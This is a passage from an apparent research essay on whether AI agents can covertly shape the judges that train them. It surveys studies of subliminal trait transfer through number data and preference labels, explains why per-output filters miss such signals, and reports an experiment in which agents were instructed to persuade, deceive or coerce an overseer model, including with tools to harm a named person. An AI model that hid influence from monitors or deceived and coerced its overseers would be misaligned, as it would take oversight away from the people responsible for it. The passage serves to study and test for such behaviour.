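A judge may also learn a trait other than its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a student's probability of giving each of 30 answers changed after it learned from a teacher with one of the corresponding traits. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, at least one other trait increased more than the teacher's own. A test that measured only the agent's known trait could therefore easily miss the largest change in the judge.

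The effects extend to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students only on numbers, starting from a base model that handles both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's trait. When an image generator used one of the cat students to interpret its prompts, it drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Colours and artistic styles hardly changed in the generated images, even though the students' representations had shifted.

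Students often picked up the teacher's topic but not its attitude to that topic. Students whose teacher loved cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students whose teacher hated cats and 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

### What a text filter would miss

The procedure for subliminal learning already includes a strict filter, but the trait still transfers. One reason is that the evidence of the trait can lie in how often each number appears across thousands of outputs. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new sequences by sampling numbers at those frequencies. These sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so order and context must matter more in OLMo. Since no single sequence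 has to look unusual, a detector that checks outputs one at a time has little evidence to work with.

The outputs do contain the information, though. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the hidden instruction from number data with a method called SALVE. It searches for the instruction that would make the base model most likely to write those numbers. If s* is the true instruction and s is a guess, the average prediction error is

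loss(s) = H + D[ p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s) ],

where H is the unavoidable randomness of the outputs and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the guess produces the same distribution of outputs as the truth. In principle, then, no instruction fits the data better than the one that generated it.

SALVE first replaces the instruction with a block of adjustable numbers and trains them to fit the data. It then prompts the model to describe the trained numbers in words, building the description one sentence at a time and keeping the sentences that best predict the data. The description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, given examples of the data and the scores of its earlier guesses, proposed instructions that named the right animal in none of 20 runs.

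The method also worked on real preference data that the researchers had selected to encourage sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. Such data is closer to what a reward model learns from. Whether testers can find influence in outputs therefore depends on how they examine them. A search that uses the right base model can find the trait where a person or a general-purpose model may see only numbers.

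Even a successful search would not show whether a particular judge had learned the trait. Hu and colleagues recovered traits from some datasets that had no effect on ordinary students, then produced the effect by changing how the students trained. So the same outputs can change one judge but not another, and testers have to examine the trained judge, either by comparing it with a retrained copy or by looking at its weights. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait by checking which words its weight changes would make more likely, without using the training data.

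A model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral student wrote several continuations of each number sequence, and a judge told to love an animal chose which ones the student should prefer. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's animal, and training on the reversed choices moved it away, though the effect was weak for pandas.

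In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found similar transfer when a judge only scored a student's invented words or numbers. Because training also changed students in ways unrelated to either animal the judges favoured, they trained students in pairs from the same starting weights, with each student in a pair scored by a judge that favoured a different animal. Of 48 combinations of model, trait and task, 17 showed clear transfer. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the transfer.

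Both experiments again study the judge's influence on the student. No published study appears to have tested whether an agent can pass a hidden trait to a judge that learns from other people's verdicts on the agent's answers. This seems most plausible when one network serves as both agent and judge, as in some of the joint training described earlier, because any change to the agent's weights also changes the judge's.

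None of these results shows a teacher acting on purpose. The researchers gave the teachers their traits, and no teacher's reward depended on what a student learned. The transfer also often looks mechanical. Kim and Choi found that telling a judge to hate an animal largely preserved its preferences for larger or smaller numbers. Much of the signal therefore came from the animal's name being in the prompt. By the definitions used here, this counts as influence but not steering. An agent could still steer a student this way if training rewarded it for changing what the student learned, and its outputs might look the same.

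### Attempts and instructions

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more overt influence. One language-model agent sought approval from another acting as an overseer. The requests concerned data protection, computer code and research methods, and the overseer had grounds to refuse each one. In some runs, the researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they also gave it tools that could penalize the overseer or harm a named person.

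They estimated two effects on the approval rate:

- **The shift when an agent attempts influence** compares runs in which the agent made the intended kind of attempt and followed its other instructions with baseline runs in which it made no attempt.
- **The shift caused by the instruction** compares all the runs in which the agent received the instruction with all the baseline runs, whatever the agent did.

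| Kind of influence | Shift when the agent attempts it | Shift caused by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 17.7 points | 18.9 points |
| Deception | 35.5 points | 31.2 points |
| Coercion | 15.0 points | 5.7 points |

Only the estimate for the instruction can safely be interpreted as causal, because the researchers decided which runs received it. The agent chose when to attempt influence, and it may have done so more often when approval was already likely. Suppose an overseer would approve 40% of requests in half of all runs and none in the other half, whatever the agent says. If the agent attempts influence only in the favourable half, those runs have an approval rate of 40%, against 20% in the baseline, so there appears to be a 20-point shift even though the attempts did nothing. Comparing all the instructed runs with the baseline correctly gives a shift of zero.

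In the study, a baseline run ended with the overseer's first decision, but an agent told to use influence could continue after a refusal. Both estimates therefore include the effect of giving the overseer more chances to approve. A better baseline would let an ordinary agent ask again just as many times.

A test for steering needs the kind of comparison that Smith and colleagues use for the instruction, counting every run in the group testers assigned it to. Counting only runs with visible attempts would have the same problem as reading outputs, because it would miss an agent that influenced its judge through innocent-looking text. Asking the judge would not solve this, since the overseers in the coercion runs never cited a threat as their reason for approving.

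The difference between the test groups would also have to change, because telling an agent to influence its overseer shows what it can do when asked, not what training has taught it to do. Testers would assign some agents to a learning overseer and others to a recording of it, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and also measure how each group's outputs change a fresh copy of the judge. That copy should grade new answers from several sources, because winning approval in one conversation may not change how the judge grades the next.
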